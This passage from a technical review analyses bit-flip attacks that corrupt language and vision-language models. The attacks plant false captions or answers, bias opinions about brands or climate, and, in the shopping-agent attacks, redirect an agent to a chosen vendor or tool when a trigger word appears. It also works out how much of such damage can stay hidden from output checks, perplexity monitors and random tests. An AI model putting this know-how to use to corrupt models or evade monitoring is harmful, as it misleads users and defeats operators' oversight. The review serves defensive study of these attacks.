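2. Take the 5,000 weights with the largest gradients and estimate the effect of each possible flip, as Progressive Bit Search does. Rank the flips by the size of the estimate, ignoring its sign.
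3. Try the top 100 flips, alone or in small groups. Regenerate the caption each time and note which flips raise J.
4. Apply the flips that helped, generate three captions and select the one with the highest J. Keep the flips if this caption beats the best J so far, and undo them if it doesn't.
5. Repeat up to ten times. Stop early if the distance is at least 0.4 and the perplexity is at most 300, or when the allowed number of flips runs out.

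The gradients measure only how strongly each weight affects the probability of the current caption, not how a flip would change its meaning or grammar. A flip that makes "on" less probable can therefore rank as high as one that makes "two" less probable. Because the ranking ignores the sign, a flip that makes the current caption *more* probable can rank just as high. BLADE first considers meaning and fluency in step 3, when it scores a real caption.

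BLADE tries each change and checks the result, so it needs no gradient of its objective. This avoids the problem Xu and colleagues had with SilentStriker, where comparing finished texts provides no useful gradient. It suits captions because they are short and quick to regenerate. However, a nearby caption is not necessarily a good one. *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (2019), which attacks captioners by altering the picture, points out that many meaningless captions surround every meaningful one.

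Haider and colleagues go further and hypothesize that gradients can predict which bits "most strongly influence meaning while leaving syntax and fluency intact". Their design can't establish this, because the acceptance test alone could be selecting those bits. A fair test would put 100 randomly chosen flips through the same trials and compare the results. The paper's random baseline doesn't appear to do this, since its description includes no step for rejecting flips that make a caption worse.

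### What keeps the captions readable

At λ = 0.005, the fluency term is almost negligible. A rise in perplexity from 50 to 300 costs

0.005 · (ln 300 − ln 50) = 0.005 · 1.79 ≈ 0.009

while the search needs a distance of 0.4 before it can stop early. An increase of 0.01 in distance is therefore enough to pay for a sixfold rise in perplexity. To cancel an increase of 0.1, the perplexity would have to rise by a factor of about 500 million.

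Haider and colleagues varied λ, the weight on the fluency penalty, from 0.0001 to 0.5 on BLIP-base, the smallest of their three captioners. The same rise in perplexity adds 0.0002 to the penalty at the lowest weight and 0.9 at the highest. With 20 flips allowed, the average grammar score out of 100 was 96.2 at the lowest weight, 96.0 at the usual one and 96.6 at the highest. The attack's success score hardly changed either. They describe the results as stable, but if a 5,000-fold change in the penalty makes no visible difference, the penalty can't be what keeps the captions grammatical.

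The perplexity limit of 300 is a stronger constraint, but only as a condition for stopping. When a caption exceeds the limit, the search keeps looking for a better one without rejecting it, so it can still end with a caption above 300 if it runs out of flips or rounds.

The choice of layers probably matters more. In all the main experiments, the attack could change only the last two cross-attention layers, which pass information from the picture to the part of the model that writes the text. Random flips in the same layers of BLIP-2 2.7B, a larger captioner, were apparently chosen without any test of fluency, yet the captions' grammar score averaged 97.3, slightly above BLADE's 96.2. Damage to these layers seems to change a caption's meaning more readily than its fluency.

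Results from other parts of BLIP-base support the same conclusion. The table gives BLADE's averages with 20 flips. Misdirection measures how misleading the caption is about the picture, and structure measures how closely the caption keeps the original's form.

| Layers open to attack | Misdirection | Structure | Grammar | Captions unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last two cross-attention layers | 26.4 | 88.5 | 96.0 | 34% |
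| Self-attention layers that process the picture | 33.2 | 84.3 | 95.5 | 28% |
| All linear layers | 51.9 | 58.8 | 91.4 | 15% |
| Whole model | 51.3 | 59.8 | 91.8 | 12% |

The last column averages over several flip counts. Attacking more of the model makes the captions far more misleading, but it also changes their structure much more and makes the grammar somewhat worse. Every row uses the same objective, so the very high structure scores in the main experiments depend heavily on the choice of layers.

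The captions also stay readable partly because BLADE often changes only a word or two, such as "wall" to "ledge", and partly because a caption is too short for errors to build up as they can in a chatbot's answer. These results don't show that the method would keep a paragraph readable.

### How the success score works

To score the attack, Haider and colleagues show OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the picture, the original caption and the new one. This is a better test of truth than embedding distance, because the judge can see whether there are two people on the bench. The judge gives several ratings from 0 to 100, and a formula combines four of them with the faithfulness of the original caption:

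score = 0.5 · (fall in faithfulness) + 0.3 · misdirection + 0.2 · subtlety · (50 + risk) / 100

Faithfulness is how accurately a caption describes the picture. If it rises, the fall is counted as zero. Subtlety is how hard the change is to notice at a glance, and risk is the harm that believing the caption could cause. If faithfulness falls from 90 to 60, misdirection is 50, subtlety is 80 and risk is 20, then the first two parts of the score are 15 each and the third is 0.2 · 80 · 0.7 = 11.2, for a total of 41.2.

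The score then drops to zero if the new caption is identical to the original, if its structure rating is below 50, or if its grammar rating is below 70. It also drops to zero if the judge marks the caption as ungrammatical, nonsensical, self-contradictory or faulty in one of two similar ways.

The gates stop gibberish from counting as a success, which is reasonable given BLADE's aim. But the structure gate also rejects some fluent captions. If the attacked model described the two people on the bench as "a brown dog swimming in a lake", the caption would be fluent and completely false, but it would probably score zero because it keeps so little of the original sentence. The score therefore measures small, misleading edits, which are only one kind of fluent corruption.

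The formula also rewards some edits that do no harm. Suppose the attack changes "sitting" to "seated", with no effect on faithfulness and no misdirection. If the judge rates subtlety at 100 and risk at 10, the level its instructions suggest for changes of style, the score is 0.2 · 100 · 0.6 = 12. A special rule gives much higher scores when the original caption's faithfulness was below 40 and the edit changed at most about one word. The score is then at least 100 minus the original faithfulness, so a one-word edit to a caption that started at 30 scores at least 70, mostly because of a mistake the captioner made before the attack.

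Haider and colleagues sometimes call the result an "attack success rate", but it is an average rating, so a score of 17 doesn't mean that 17% of the attacks succeeded.

### Results on three captioners

The researchers attacked BLIP-base and two versions of BLIP-2, which joins an image model to a language model with 2.7 or 6.7 billion parameters. They used 100 pictures each from Flickr8k and COCO, two collections of captioned photographs, and allowed 1 to 100 bit flips. For comparison, they ran random flips, Progressive Bit Search and AttentionBreaker with the same numbers of flips.

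The table shows the averages for a single flip in BLIP-2 2.7B on Flickr8k.

| Method | Misdirection | Faithfulness after attack | Structure | Grammar | Success score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random flips | 12.0 | 83.2 | 95.0 | 97.3 | 10.79 |
| Progressive Bit Search | 55.9 | 42.1 | 49.5 | 91.4 | 6.99 |
| AttentionBreaker | 12.6 | 77.7 | 95.2 | 98.0 | 7.33 |
| BLADE | 18.4 | 76.3 | 93.0 | 96.2 | 17.38 |

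BLADE has the highest success score. The paper's main claims, that BLADE scores about 2.4 times as high as the two published methods and 1.6 times as high as random flips, closely match these figures. On COCO, with a different captioner, BLADE scored 17.43 for one flip and random flips scored 13.16.

Progressive Bit Search misleads far more, but it also changes the captions so much that the gates remove most of its points. It was not designed to pass these gates, so its low score is weak evidence of how well it does what it was built for. AttentionBreaker scores low because it often doesn't change the caption at all. Averaged over all flip counts, it left 76% of these captions unchanged, compared with 53% for random flips, 27% for BLADE and 9% for Progressive Bit Search. Across all three captioners and both datasets, BLADE left between 18% and 35% unchanged.

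BLADE's captions aren't very false on average. They score 76.3 for faithfulness, only slightly below AttentionBreaker's 77.7, even though most of AttentionBreaker's captions are the same as the originals.

#### Five judges

Haider and colleagues had five models judge the attacks on BLIP-2 6.7B. With one flip, every judge scored BLADE between 2 and 3.5 times as high as random flips. This is good evidence that the ranking of those two methods doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini, though the scores varied a lot between judges, from 3.8 to 17.7 for BLADE.

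The choice of judge does matter for grammar. These are the average grammar ratings after 100 flips.

| Judge | Progressive Bit Search | BLADE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.4 | 98.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.8 | 97.0 |

GPT-4o-mini gave high ratings to captions that the other two judges rated as badly broken, so a high rating from it is weak evidence of good grammar. The two stricter judges still rated BLADE's captions very highly, which is stronger evidence that the captions read well than the paper's main results are.

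#### A simpler attack sometimes scores higher

The supplement to Haider and colleagues' paper contains exceptions to their claim that BLADE has the highest success score at every number of flips. When the attacks could change any part of BLIP-base, Progressive Bit Search scored 28.99 with one flip and 30.75 with two, while BLADE scored 19.71 and 18.84. From the third flip on, Progressive Bit Search damaged the captions too much and its score fell, reaching zero at 40 flips.

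An attacker could therefore beat BLADE on BLADE's own measure in this test by running the 2019 method and stopping after two flips. That would keep the captions readable much more simply than searching over hundreds of trial captions. The advantage was much smaller or absent when the attacks could change only the last two cross-attention layers.

The supplement also has a table labeled as BLADE's results on the whole model, but it repeats the figures for random flips, evidently by mistake. From that table, the researchers conclude that attacking the whole model works less well than attacking its linear layers. But in the direct comparison with other methods, the two perform about equally well.

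### How much of the score comes from the flips

Unchanged captions always score zero, so dividing the average score for all captions by the share that changed gives the average for the changed ones. The supplement has enough data to do this for two of the captioners on Flickr8k, using averages over all the flip counts.

| Captioner | Method | Average score | Captions changed | Score per changed caption |
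| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLIP-2 6.7B | Random flips | 7.8 | 31% | 25 |
| BLIP-2 6.7B | BLADE | 15.7 | 69% | 23 |
| BLIP-base | Random flips | 11.9 | 57% | 21 |
| BLIP-base | BLADE | 16.0 | 66% | 24 |

BLADE leads mostly because it changes more captions. The captions that change score about the same after random flips as after BLADE's search, and a subtle but harmless rewording would get about half that score.

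The results for random flips are themselves suspicious. In BLIP-2 2.7B, random flips scored 10.79 with one flip and 10.30 with a hundred. If the flips were changing the captions, a hundred should have a larger effect than one. DeepSeek-VL, another of the five judges, gave ratings that are even harder to explain. For BLIP-2 6.7B, its average ratings were exactly the same after 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 and 40 random flips. It gave different ratings to the other attacks, so the captions probably stayed nearly the same as the number of random flips increased. Yet about 31% of the captions differed from the originals.

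Something other than the flips most likely changed those captions. For example, the original captions might come from the model before its conversion to INT8, or from a different way of choosing words. If so, the score for random flips is largely due to the setup, and part of BLADE's score could be too.

Other work suggests that random INT8 flips should do very little. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. A few chosen flips reduced the robots' success rate to zero, while hundreds of random flips were harmless. The comparison is loose because a robot can still finish its task if its movements change slightly, whereas one different word counts as a changed caption.

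BLADE's way of choosing captions could also produce changes that no flip caused. A captioner often uses beam search, which develops several partial captions side by side and normally outputs the most probable one at the end. BLADE generates three captions this way and picks the one with the highest J, which may be less probable than the one the deployed captioner would output. Suppose the undamaged model's first choice is "two people sitting on a bench" and its third is "a man sitting on a bench". BLADE could apply a flip that has no effect, select the third caption and record a success.

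Applying the same selection to a run with no flips would show how often this happens, but the paper doesn't report such a run. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* has a better control: it compared each flipped model with an unflipped one put through the same INT8 conversion, so the effects of conversion couldn't be mistaken for those of a flip.

Some of BLADE's effect must still come from the flips. When BLADE could change any part of BLIP-base, misdirection rose from 34 with one flip to 63 with a hundred, while misdirection from random flips stayed between 24 and 29. Selecting among three captions from an undamaged model couldn't produce a steady rise like that. But when BLADE was limited to the last two cross-attention layers, misdirection was 25 with one flip and 26 with a hundred, so the main experiments are much weaker evidence that the flips are responsible.

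### One picture at a time

BLADE starts a new search for every picture, and its objective requires a reference caption for each one. An attacker would therefore have to know in advance which photograph the victim was going to caption. This is rarely possible with an automated camera or a service that captions users' photographs.

It also makes the attack hard to carry out in memory. An attacker who followed the published procedure would have to flip a new set of bits for each photograph. The researchers only simulated the flips and did not restrict them to bits and positions that a real memory chip could flip.

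The attack would be much more practical if flips found for one image also worked on others, but the supplement doesn't test this. Its section on generalization covers the same attack on GIT-base, a captioner of a different design. BLADE scored 21.12 there with one flip, which shows that the search can work on another model.

A damaged weight stays damaged for every later picture, so how easy the attack is to notice also depends on what it does to other captions. Many of the single flips in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* pushed vision-language models toward the same word or a blank on most questions. A flip that changes "two people" to "a man" in one photograph's caption might not affect the next caption, or it might put a man in every caption. BLADE's objective doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, because it includes only the caption under attack.

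## From late 2025: changing chosen answers and leaving the rest correct

SilentStriker makes a model wrong about almost everything, and its loss needs a separate term to keep the text readable. Readability is much less of a problem for an attacker who wants only a few false answers. If the bit flips change what a model writes about the first US president and little else, its other answers read as well as before and its accuracy scores hardly move. From late 2025, several papers presented attacks designed to cause this kind of selective failure. Bit-flip attacks that remove a model's safety training are similarly selective because they leave most ordinary answers intact.

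T-BFA, an attack with the same aim, made a classifier label hens as geese but keep other classes correct. The classifier only had to output "goose", whereas a language model has to put a false name in the right place in a sentence, with suitable words around it.

### Steering answers without gradients

The attacker in *Invisible Hands* (November 2025) searches a public model with the victim's design for bits to flip, and needs neither gradients nor the victim's weights or data. The main attack tries to raise perplexity above 100, the point where the researchers consider a model's text no longer coherent, so it isn't selective. Flipping one bit in a 4-bit Llama-2-7B raised its WikiText perplexity from 13.8 to 665 and cut its MMLU accuracy from 39.5% to 23.5%, about the same as guessing. INT8 models needed at most 16 flips.

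The researchers also tried a targeted attack to make the models choose option C on ARC-Easy's multiple-choice science questions. They let the attacker see the test questions, so the attack was no longer data-free. Two flips in Llama-2-7B raised the success rate from 25.3% to 100%, and four in Mistral-7B raised it from 16.9% to 90.1%.

It is unclear what these rates measure. The researchers describe forcing a model to choose a preset class, but they define success as the percentage of target-class questions that the model gets wrong. A score of 100% therefore means that the model missed every question whose correct answer was C, which a completely broken model could also do. They don't report the model's accuracy on other questions or the quality of its text after this attack. At best, the attack steers the model's choice of letter, which is much closer to misclassifying a picture than to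 writing a false sentence.

The paper also offers little support for the claim that the attacker doesn't need the victim's weights, because the victims in its experiments are public models. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* provides a better test, because it uses this ranking as one of its five search methods. In Mistral-7B, 63 of the 64 flips cut accuracy by less than a tenth and one cut it by at least half. In each of the three vision-language models built on Mistral-7B, exactly one flip again cut accuracy by at least half. A dangerous position can apparently remain dangerous after further training, but flipping most of the top-ranked bits does little harm.

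### A false first president

In *TFL* (February 2026), Guo and colleagues made language models give chosen false answers to two questions. The attacked Llama 3.1 8B named John Adams as the first president of the United States, and the attacked Qwen3-8B named William Henry Harrison. Both named Mount Chimborazo as the highest mountain in the world.

The loss counts only the tokens of the attacker's keywords.

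keyword loss = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(keyword token)

Here n is the number of keyword tokens in the false answer, such as "John" and "Adams". If their probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.9, the negative logarithms are 9.2 and 0.1, and the loss is about 4.7. Raising the probability of "John" to 0.6 cuts the loss to about 0.3. The loss excludes the words "The first president of the United States was", whereas NMT-Stroke lowers the cross-entropy of an entire target sentence.

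This loss does not reward readable text. The sentence stays fluent largely because of how the researchers choose the false name. They pick a token that could start a person's name from the 20 that score highest where the undamaged model would write "George". In Llama 3.1 8B, "George" scores 26.4 and "John" scores 17.4, so "George" is about 8,000 times as likely. They then put "John" into the answer, and the undamaged model continues with "Adams". The attack mainly has to change one token, and the model supplies the rest of a grammatical sentence.

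An unrelated name is much harder to insert. The researchers also tried the Japanese given name "Sakiko", whose first token has a score of 10.25 in Llama 3.1 8B. "George" is about 10 million times as likely.

#### Penalizing damage elsewhere

Each round of the search tries the 100 flips that SBFA's ranking puts first and gives each a second score.

auxiliary score = relative fall in keyword loss − relative fall in MMLU accuracy

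Suppose the keyword loss is 6 and MMLU accuracy is 70%. Flip A halves both the loss and the accuracy, so it scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Flip B cuts the loss to 4.5 and leaves accuracy at 69%, so it scores 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. The search should choose B, although A does more to promote the false answer. Guo and colleagues write that the search picks the flip with the lowest score, but this must be a slip, because a higher score is better under their formula. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, they replaced MMLU accuracy with the loss on WikiText to save time.

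The search applies the best flip and repeats until the false answers appear or it reaches 50 flips. On Qwen3-8B, each round took about seven minutes, most of it spent testing for side effects.

For each target question, the researchers also had GPT-5 supply two related questions whose answers should stay the same. It is hard to see how these protect anything, because the published loss counts only the attacker's keywords, and the correct answer to a related question would usually contain none of them.

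#### How a flip can be selective

In the main experiments, the search could flip bits only in the last layer, which computes the token scores. As with BitHydra, each flip there changes one token's score but not the relative odds of the other tokens, so a few flips are unlikely to make the output ungrammatical.

Suppose a flip raises one of the weights for "John" by 0.5. If the incoming value is 20 where the model would write "George", the score of "John" rises by 10, which is enough to overtake "George". Where the value is 1, the score rises by only 0.5, which rarely changes the output. But "John" gains 10 wherever the value is 20, so the side effects depend on which other passages produce similarly high values. Passages where the model is about to write someone's name are likely to do so.

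#### Results and side effects

The attack produced both false answers in all three models. The table gives the number of flips and the accuracy afterwards on reading comprehension (DROP), mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (TriviaQA), with INT8 first and BF16 second.

| Model | Flips | DROP | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13, 14 | 56%, 54% | 65%, 75% | 36%, 37% |
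| Qwen3-8B | 4, 3 | 76%, 71% | 81%, 85% | 48%, 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7, 7 | 62%, 67% | 65%, 68% | 52%, 51% |

Other tables in the paper present the INT8 figures as BF16 results, so it is uncertain which format they belong to.

These scores are far above SilentStriker's, but Guo and colleagues don't report the scores of the undamaged models. Xu and colleagues report them for an INT8 Llama 3.1 8B. If the two groups ran the tests in roughly the same way, the attack did no harm to reading comprehension or mathematics but cut accuracy on general knowledge from about 75% to 36%. That would be a serious side effect for an attack described in its paper's abstract as causing "almost no or minor degradation on unrelated inputs".

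The paper's results for separate false answers in Qwen3-8B point the same way, and they don't depend on another group's setup.

| False answer | Flips | DROP | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| William Henry Harrison | 1 | 75% | 84% | 49% |
| Mount Chimborazo | 3 | 78% | 83% | 62% |
| Sakiko | 8 | 69% | 68% | 33% |
| Mount Anon (invented) | 14 | 59% | 61% | 36% |

The single flip for Harrison lowered the model's TriviaQA score by at least 13 points, unless the Chimborazo attack somehow improved the model's general knowledge. Many trivia questions ask for a person, so one explanation is that the attacked model writes "William" too often. This would mostly not show up in DROP and GSM8K, because many of their answers are numbers, or in the search's MMLU check, because its answers are letters. The researchers don't say how many test questions they used, and chance could account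 for part of the gap.

The unrelated names needed more flips and did more damage. Inserting "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" together took 32 flips and left TriviaQA accuracy at 32%.

The side effects can be much worse when the search covers the whole model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attack needed only four flips, but accuracy fell to 24% on DROP, 0% on GSM8K and 6% on TriviaQA, even with the auxiliary score. That score ranks the candidates but sets no limit on the damage, so the search can still choose a flip that ruins the model if it promotes the false answer strongly enough. The auxiliary score did help in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, where a search of the whole model needed nine flips and left 62% accuracy on GSM8K, while the attack without the score failed after 50 flips and left 4%.

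#### What counts as success

The attack counts as successful if the false keywords appear in the answers to two questions. The researchers don't test rewordings such as "Who was America's first president?", so the false answer might disappear when a user phrases the question differently. They also don't report how often the related questions kept their correct answers.

They also do not rate how natural the text is. The best evidence is indirect, since a model that solves 65% to 85% of school mathematics problems must still be writing sensible working. That is persuasive for the attacks on the last layer, but a judge could easily have rated the two false answers too.

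### Changing an opinion

In *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change a model's attitude to a whole topic. Their attack, CogBias, makes a model praise Coca-Cola and disparage Pepsi, or makes it more sceptical about climate change. Readers may find this harder to notice than a false answer about a president, because they can't check an opinion about a drink in a reference book.

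The researchers need a gradient for the attitude of a text to guide the search. Xu and colleagues had rejected a similar idea for SilentStriker because picking words destroys the gradient. Yan and colleagues avoid this by giving a sentiment classifier a blend of the possible tokens at each position, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the model gives "great" a probability of 0.6 and "bland" 0.4, the classifier receives the numbers that represent "great" multiplied by 0.6, plus those for "bland" multiplied by 0.4. A small change in a weight then slightly shifts the blend and the classifier's score.

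Besides the term for the shift in sentiment, the full loss has four others. They reward consistent attitudes over repeated answers, unchanged behaviour on unrelated prompts, similar results when the user rewords the question, and small changes to the weights. No term measures fluency directly.

The classifier scores each answer from −1 to 1, and an attack succeeds on a prompt if the score moves more than 0.2 in the intended direction. The table gives the success rate on 78 prompts that the search had not used.

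| Topic and condition | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brands, undamaged | 12.8% | 15.4% | 10.3% |
| Brands, attacked | 84.6% | 71.8% | 62.8% |
| Climate, undamaged | 10.3% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Climate, attacked | 80.8% | 71.4% | 59.0% |

An undamaged model "succeeds" about a tenth of the time because it draws its words at random, so two answers to the same prompt can differ in tone. The attack has a far larger effect than this random variation. In Llama-3.2-3B, the brand attack's 12 flips raised the average score by 0.58 for Coca-Cola and lowered it by 0.61 for Pepsi.

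The researchers measured side effects only for the brand attack on Llama-3.2-3B, and these were tiny. WikiText perplexity rose by 0.06%, MMLU accuracy hardly changed, and the scores for 14 other brands moved by an average of 0.021. These effects are much smaller than TFL's on TriviaQA, but the researchers ran no comparable test where the model has to write answers to general-knowledge questions.

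In one example, the undamaged model answers that whether Coca-Cola is a good soda depends on taste and health concerns, while the attacked model calls it "a fantastic and delicious soda". Another answer makes a factual claim, that Pepsi has no environmental strategies. All the printed examples are fluent, but the researchers print only a few, some of them as excerpts.

The climate examples are weaker. When asked whether climate action will affect the economy, the attacked model instead describes the costs and agricultural losses that climate change causes. This answer is less favourable to climate action than the undamaged model's, but it isn't scepticism about climate change. A shift of 0.2 may sometimes reflect a gloomier tone rather than the stance the attacker wanted.

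### When the output is an action

An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a shop's search function. In *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked shopping agents and other agents that use tools, with a method they call Flip-Agent.

The attack responds to a trigger, which can be an ordinary word that users type anyway. In one version, a request for "sneakers" makes the agent recommend Adidas. In another, the trigger appears partway through the task, for example when a search returns a list of brands that includes Adidas. A third version changes which tool the agent uses but is meant to leave the final answer the same, so the agent might search Alibaba instead of Walmart and still recommend the same shoes.

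As in T-BFA, one term of the loss favours the attacker's output and another keeps other outputs the same. Wang and colleagues add a term that strengthens the model's attention to the trigger, and one that makes the text after the attacker's words match what the undamaged model would have written. The last term is needed because the next step of the program has to read the output. The attacker's words therefore have to fit a format that software can process, whereas a false name in a chatbot's answer only has to fit its sentence.

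In each version, the researchers attacked six 8-bit models with 50 flips per attack. The success rate is the share of triggered tasks in which the agent chooses the attacker's vendor or tool. For the first two versions, normal behaviour is the share of tasks without the trigger in which the final output matches the undamaged agent's. For tool choice, this measure covers tasks with and without the trigger.

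| Attack | Success rate | Normal behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger in the user's request | 93% to 99% | 90% to 100% |
| Trigger in a later step | 22% to 94% | 75% to 95% |
| Choice of tool | 67% to 100% | 90% to 98% |

The second version works less well, which the researchers attribute to the much longer inputs in later steps. It also isn't very selective in some models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it changed the outcome of a quarter of the tasks without the trigger.

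In the first two versions, every normal-behaviour rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the tests used few tasks. The tables don't show how often an undamaged agent would have picked the attacker's vendor anyway. The evidence for the attention term is also doubtful, because the success rates without it match those of a competing attack to the decimal for all six models. One set may have been copied by mistake.

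An attacker doesn't need to make an agent's intermediate steps fluent if people never read them. A person who asks for running shoes sees a sensible recommendation and may never learn which platform the agent searched. According to Wang and colleagues, an attacker could use this to redirect shopping traffic, inflate a service's usage or secretly collect users' queries. An agent that can also complete purchases may spend the money before anyone sees any text.

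## How much damage can stay hidden from checks on the output

Whether someone notices an attack depends on what they can compare the output with. With only the text, they can judge how well it reads. If they also know the correct answers, they can count the mistakes. With an undamaged copy of the model, they can look for any difference in output, even between two correct answers. The table gives the simplest check that should expose each of five attacks, starting with the easiest.

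| Attack | Flips | Damage | What keeps the text fluent | Simplest check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenBFA | 3 | MMLU accuracy falls from 67.3% to 0% | nothing | read one answer |
| NMT-Stroke | 39 to 79 | the attacker's sentence replaces 92% to 99% of translations | the attacker picks a fluent sentence | translate two different sentences |
| SilentStriker | 50 | GSM8K accuracy falls from 65.7% to 7.6% | a perplexity term in the loss | ask ten questions with known answers |
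| BLADE | 1 to 100 per picture | one picture's caption becomes less accurate | mostly the choice of layers | look at the picture |
| TFL | 3 to 14 | two chosen answers become false, and others suffer | a false name the model already finds likely | ask the two questions, or about 30 trivia questions |

### A big loss of accuracy needs a big change in the output

An attacker who makes a model much less accurate must also make its answers very different overall, even if the text stays fluent. Total variation distance measures this difference. For one question, let P(y) be the probability that the undamaged model gives the answer y, and Q(y) the probability that the corrupted model does.

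distance = ½ · Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The total variation distance between two models is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if they never give the same answer. Suppose the undamaged model answers "Lima" 90% of the time and "Cusco" 10%, while the corrupted one answers "Lima" 20% of the time and "Arequipa" 80%. The differences are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.8, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.8.

The distance is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers. Here that set is "Lima" and "Cusco" together, with probabilities of 1 and 0.2. The correct answers are one such set, so the fall in accuracy on a question can't exceed the distance. In the example, accuracy falls by 0.7. Averaging over a fixed list of questions gives

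fall in accuracy ≤ average distance

Xu and colleagues report that SilentStriker cut accuracy from 65.7% to 7.6%. The average distance is therefore at least 0.581, however fluent the text is. If the program always picks the most probable token, at least 58.1% of the answers must have changed. GenBFA, which made the same model produce gibberish, cut its accuracy to 0%. That implies a distance of at least 0.657, so the fluent attack's minimum is nearly as large. For SilentStriker's attack on the larger QwQ-32B, the minimum is 0.856.

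Fluency hides damage only from checks on the form of the text. A corrupted model could swap the names of capital cities and otherwise write the same sentences. Its answers to questions about capitals could then be at a distance of 1 from the originals, even though their length, grammar and naturalness are unchanged. A score computed from the text can never differ more between the two models than the text does, and it can differ much less. SilentStriker doesn't hide its damage this well, since even a lenient judge rated its answers less natural.

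A large distance alone doesn't mean that anything is wrong. A model that starts answering "The capital is Lima" instead of "Lima" has changed its output completely but lost no accuracy.

### Ten questions with known answers

A known-answer test checks directly for a fall in accuracy. Suppose an operator asks the model ten randomly chosen GSM8K questions and raises an alarm if it gets two or fewer right. If the questions are independent, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution.

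P(alarm) = Σ for k = 0 to 2 of C(10, k) · aᵏ · (1 − a)^(10 − k)

Here a is the model's accuracy and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of ten. The alarm goes off about 0.4% of the time when a is 0.657 and about 96.5% of the time when a is 0.076. Moving the threshold to reduce false alarms makes missed damage more likely, and moving it the other way does the reverse.

| Alarm at this many correct or fewer | False alarm on the undamaged model | Alarm on the corrupted model |
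| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05% | 82.7% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 99.5% |

An operator who ran the middle version every hour with new questions would get about 37 false alarms a year. Requiring a second test to confirm each alarm would cut this to about one every six or seven years, and the two tests together would still detect the corrupted model 93% of the time.

The operator can do better by using only questions that the undamaged model gets right. If the undamaged model answers 65.7% of all questions correctly and the corrupted model answers 7.6%, the corrupted model can get at most 7.6 / 65.7, or about 12%, of these right. Two such questions would expose it about 99% of the time. This assumes that the undamaged model answers them correctly on every run, which is more likely if the program always picks the most probable token.

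These calculations depend on which subject the questions test. TFL left Llama 3.1 8B with 65% accuracy on GSM8K, so the ten-question mathematics test would catch it about 0.5% of the time, hardly more often than it raises a false alarm. Trivia questions should work better. A rough estimate, which combines the results of Xu and colleagues with those of Guo and colleagues, is that the model's TriviaQA accuracy fell from 74.8% to 36%. If so, an operator who asked 30 trivia questions and raised an alarm at 16 or fewer correct answers would catch the attacked model 98% of the time, with false alarms 0.9% of the time.

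### When an attack changes very few answers

A more selective attack can escape random testing. If it changes the answer to one prompt in 1,000, the chance that n random prompts all miss the change is 0.999ⁿ. A tester would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of encountering at least one changed answer.

Asking an affected question may also not be enough to detect the attack. A model with 65.7% accuracy would get about 1,029 of 3,000 questions wrong even without an attack, and chance typically moves that total by about 26, so three extra mistakes would not be noticeable. The operator would have to compare each answer with the undamaged model's answer to the same question.

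No cleverer analysis of the answers can get around this. If d is the average distance over ordinary prompts, then for any test that uses n random prompts and one answer to each,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If an attack affects one prompt in 1,000, a test using 100 random prompts can have a detection rate at most 9.5 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. Overall accuracy can fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. Rare damage can therefore stay hidden from random tests, but it can still be serious if the affected question is about the dose of a drug.

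Testers can choose their questions deliberately, and a short list of basic ones could easily include both of TFL's targets, which are very well-known facts. Bit flips may also be too imprecise to be this selective. TFL aimed at two questions and apparently damaged much of the model's general knowledge, though CogBias, the attack on opinions about brands, had much smaller measured side effects.

### Perplexity checks

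An operator who can read the model's probabilities can run it on a fixed text and compare its perplexity with a recorded value. No sampling is involved, so in an unchanged setup the result should vary only slightly. The natural unit is the change in cross-entropy per token, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two perplexities. For SilentStriker,

ln(60.4 / 19.5) ≈ 1.13

The unit is the nat, which is based on natural logarithms. The table uses Xu and colleagues' WikiText results for Llama 3.1 8B. Every row except the conversion to FP4 compares the INT8 model before and after an attack.

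| Change to the model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Nats per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenBFA | 19.5 | 550,000 | +10.2 |
| SilentStriker | 19.5 | 60.4 | +1.13 |
| PrisonBreak | 19.5 | 33.1 | +0.53 |
| Conversion from INT8 to FP4, no attack | 19.5 | 20.7 | +0.06 |
| SilentStriker's search with only the perplexity term | 19.5 | 14.1 | −0.32 |

SilentStriker raises perplexity about 19 times as much as converting the model to FP4 does, so a simple monitor should catch it easily. PrisonBreak, which removes a model's safety training, cut GSM8K accuracy by less than six points but still increased perplexity by 70%. The 50 flips in the last row made the text more predictable, which is a reason to raise an alarm when perplexity falls as well as when it rises.

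The monitor would probably miss CogBias, which raised WikiText perplexity by only 0.06%, or 0.0006 nats per token. Guo and colleagues report perplexities for TFL only after the attack, so we don't know how much they changed.

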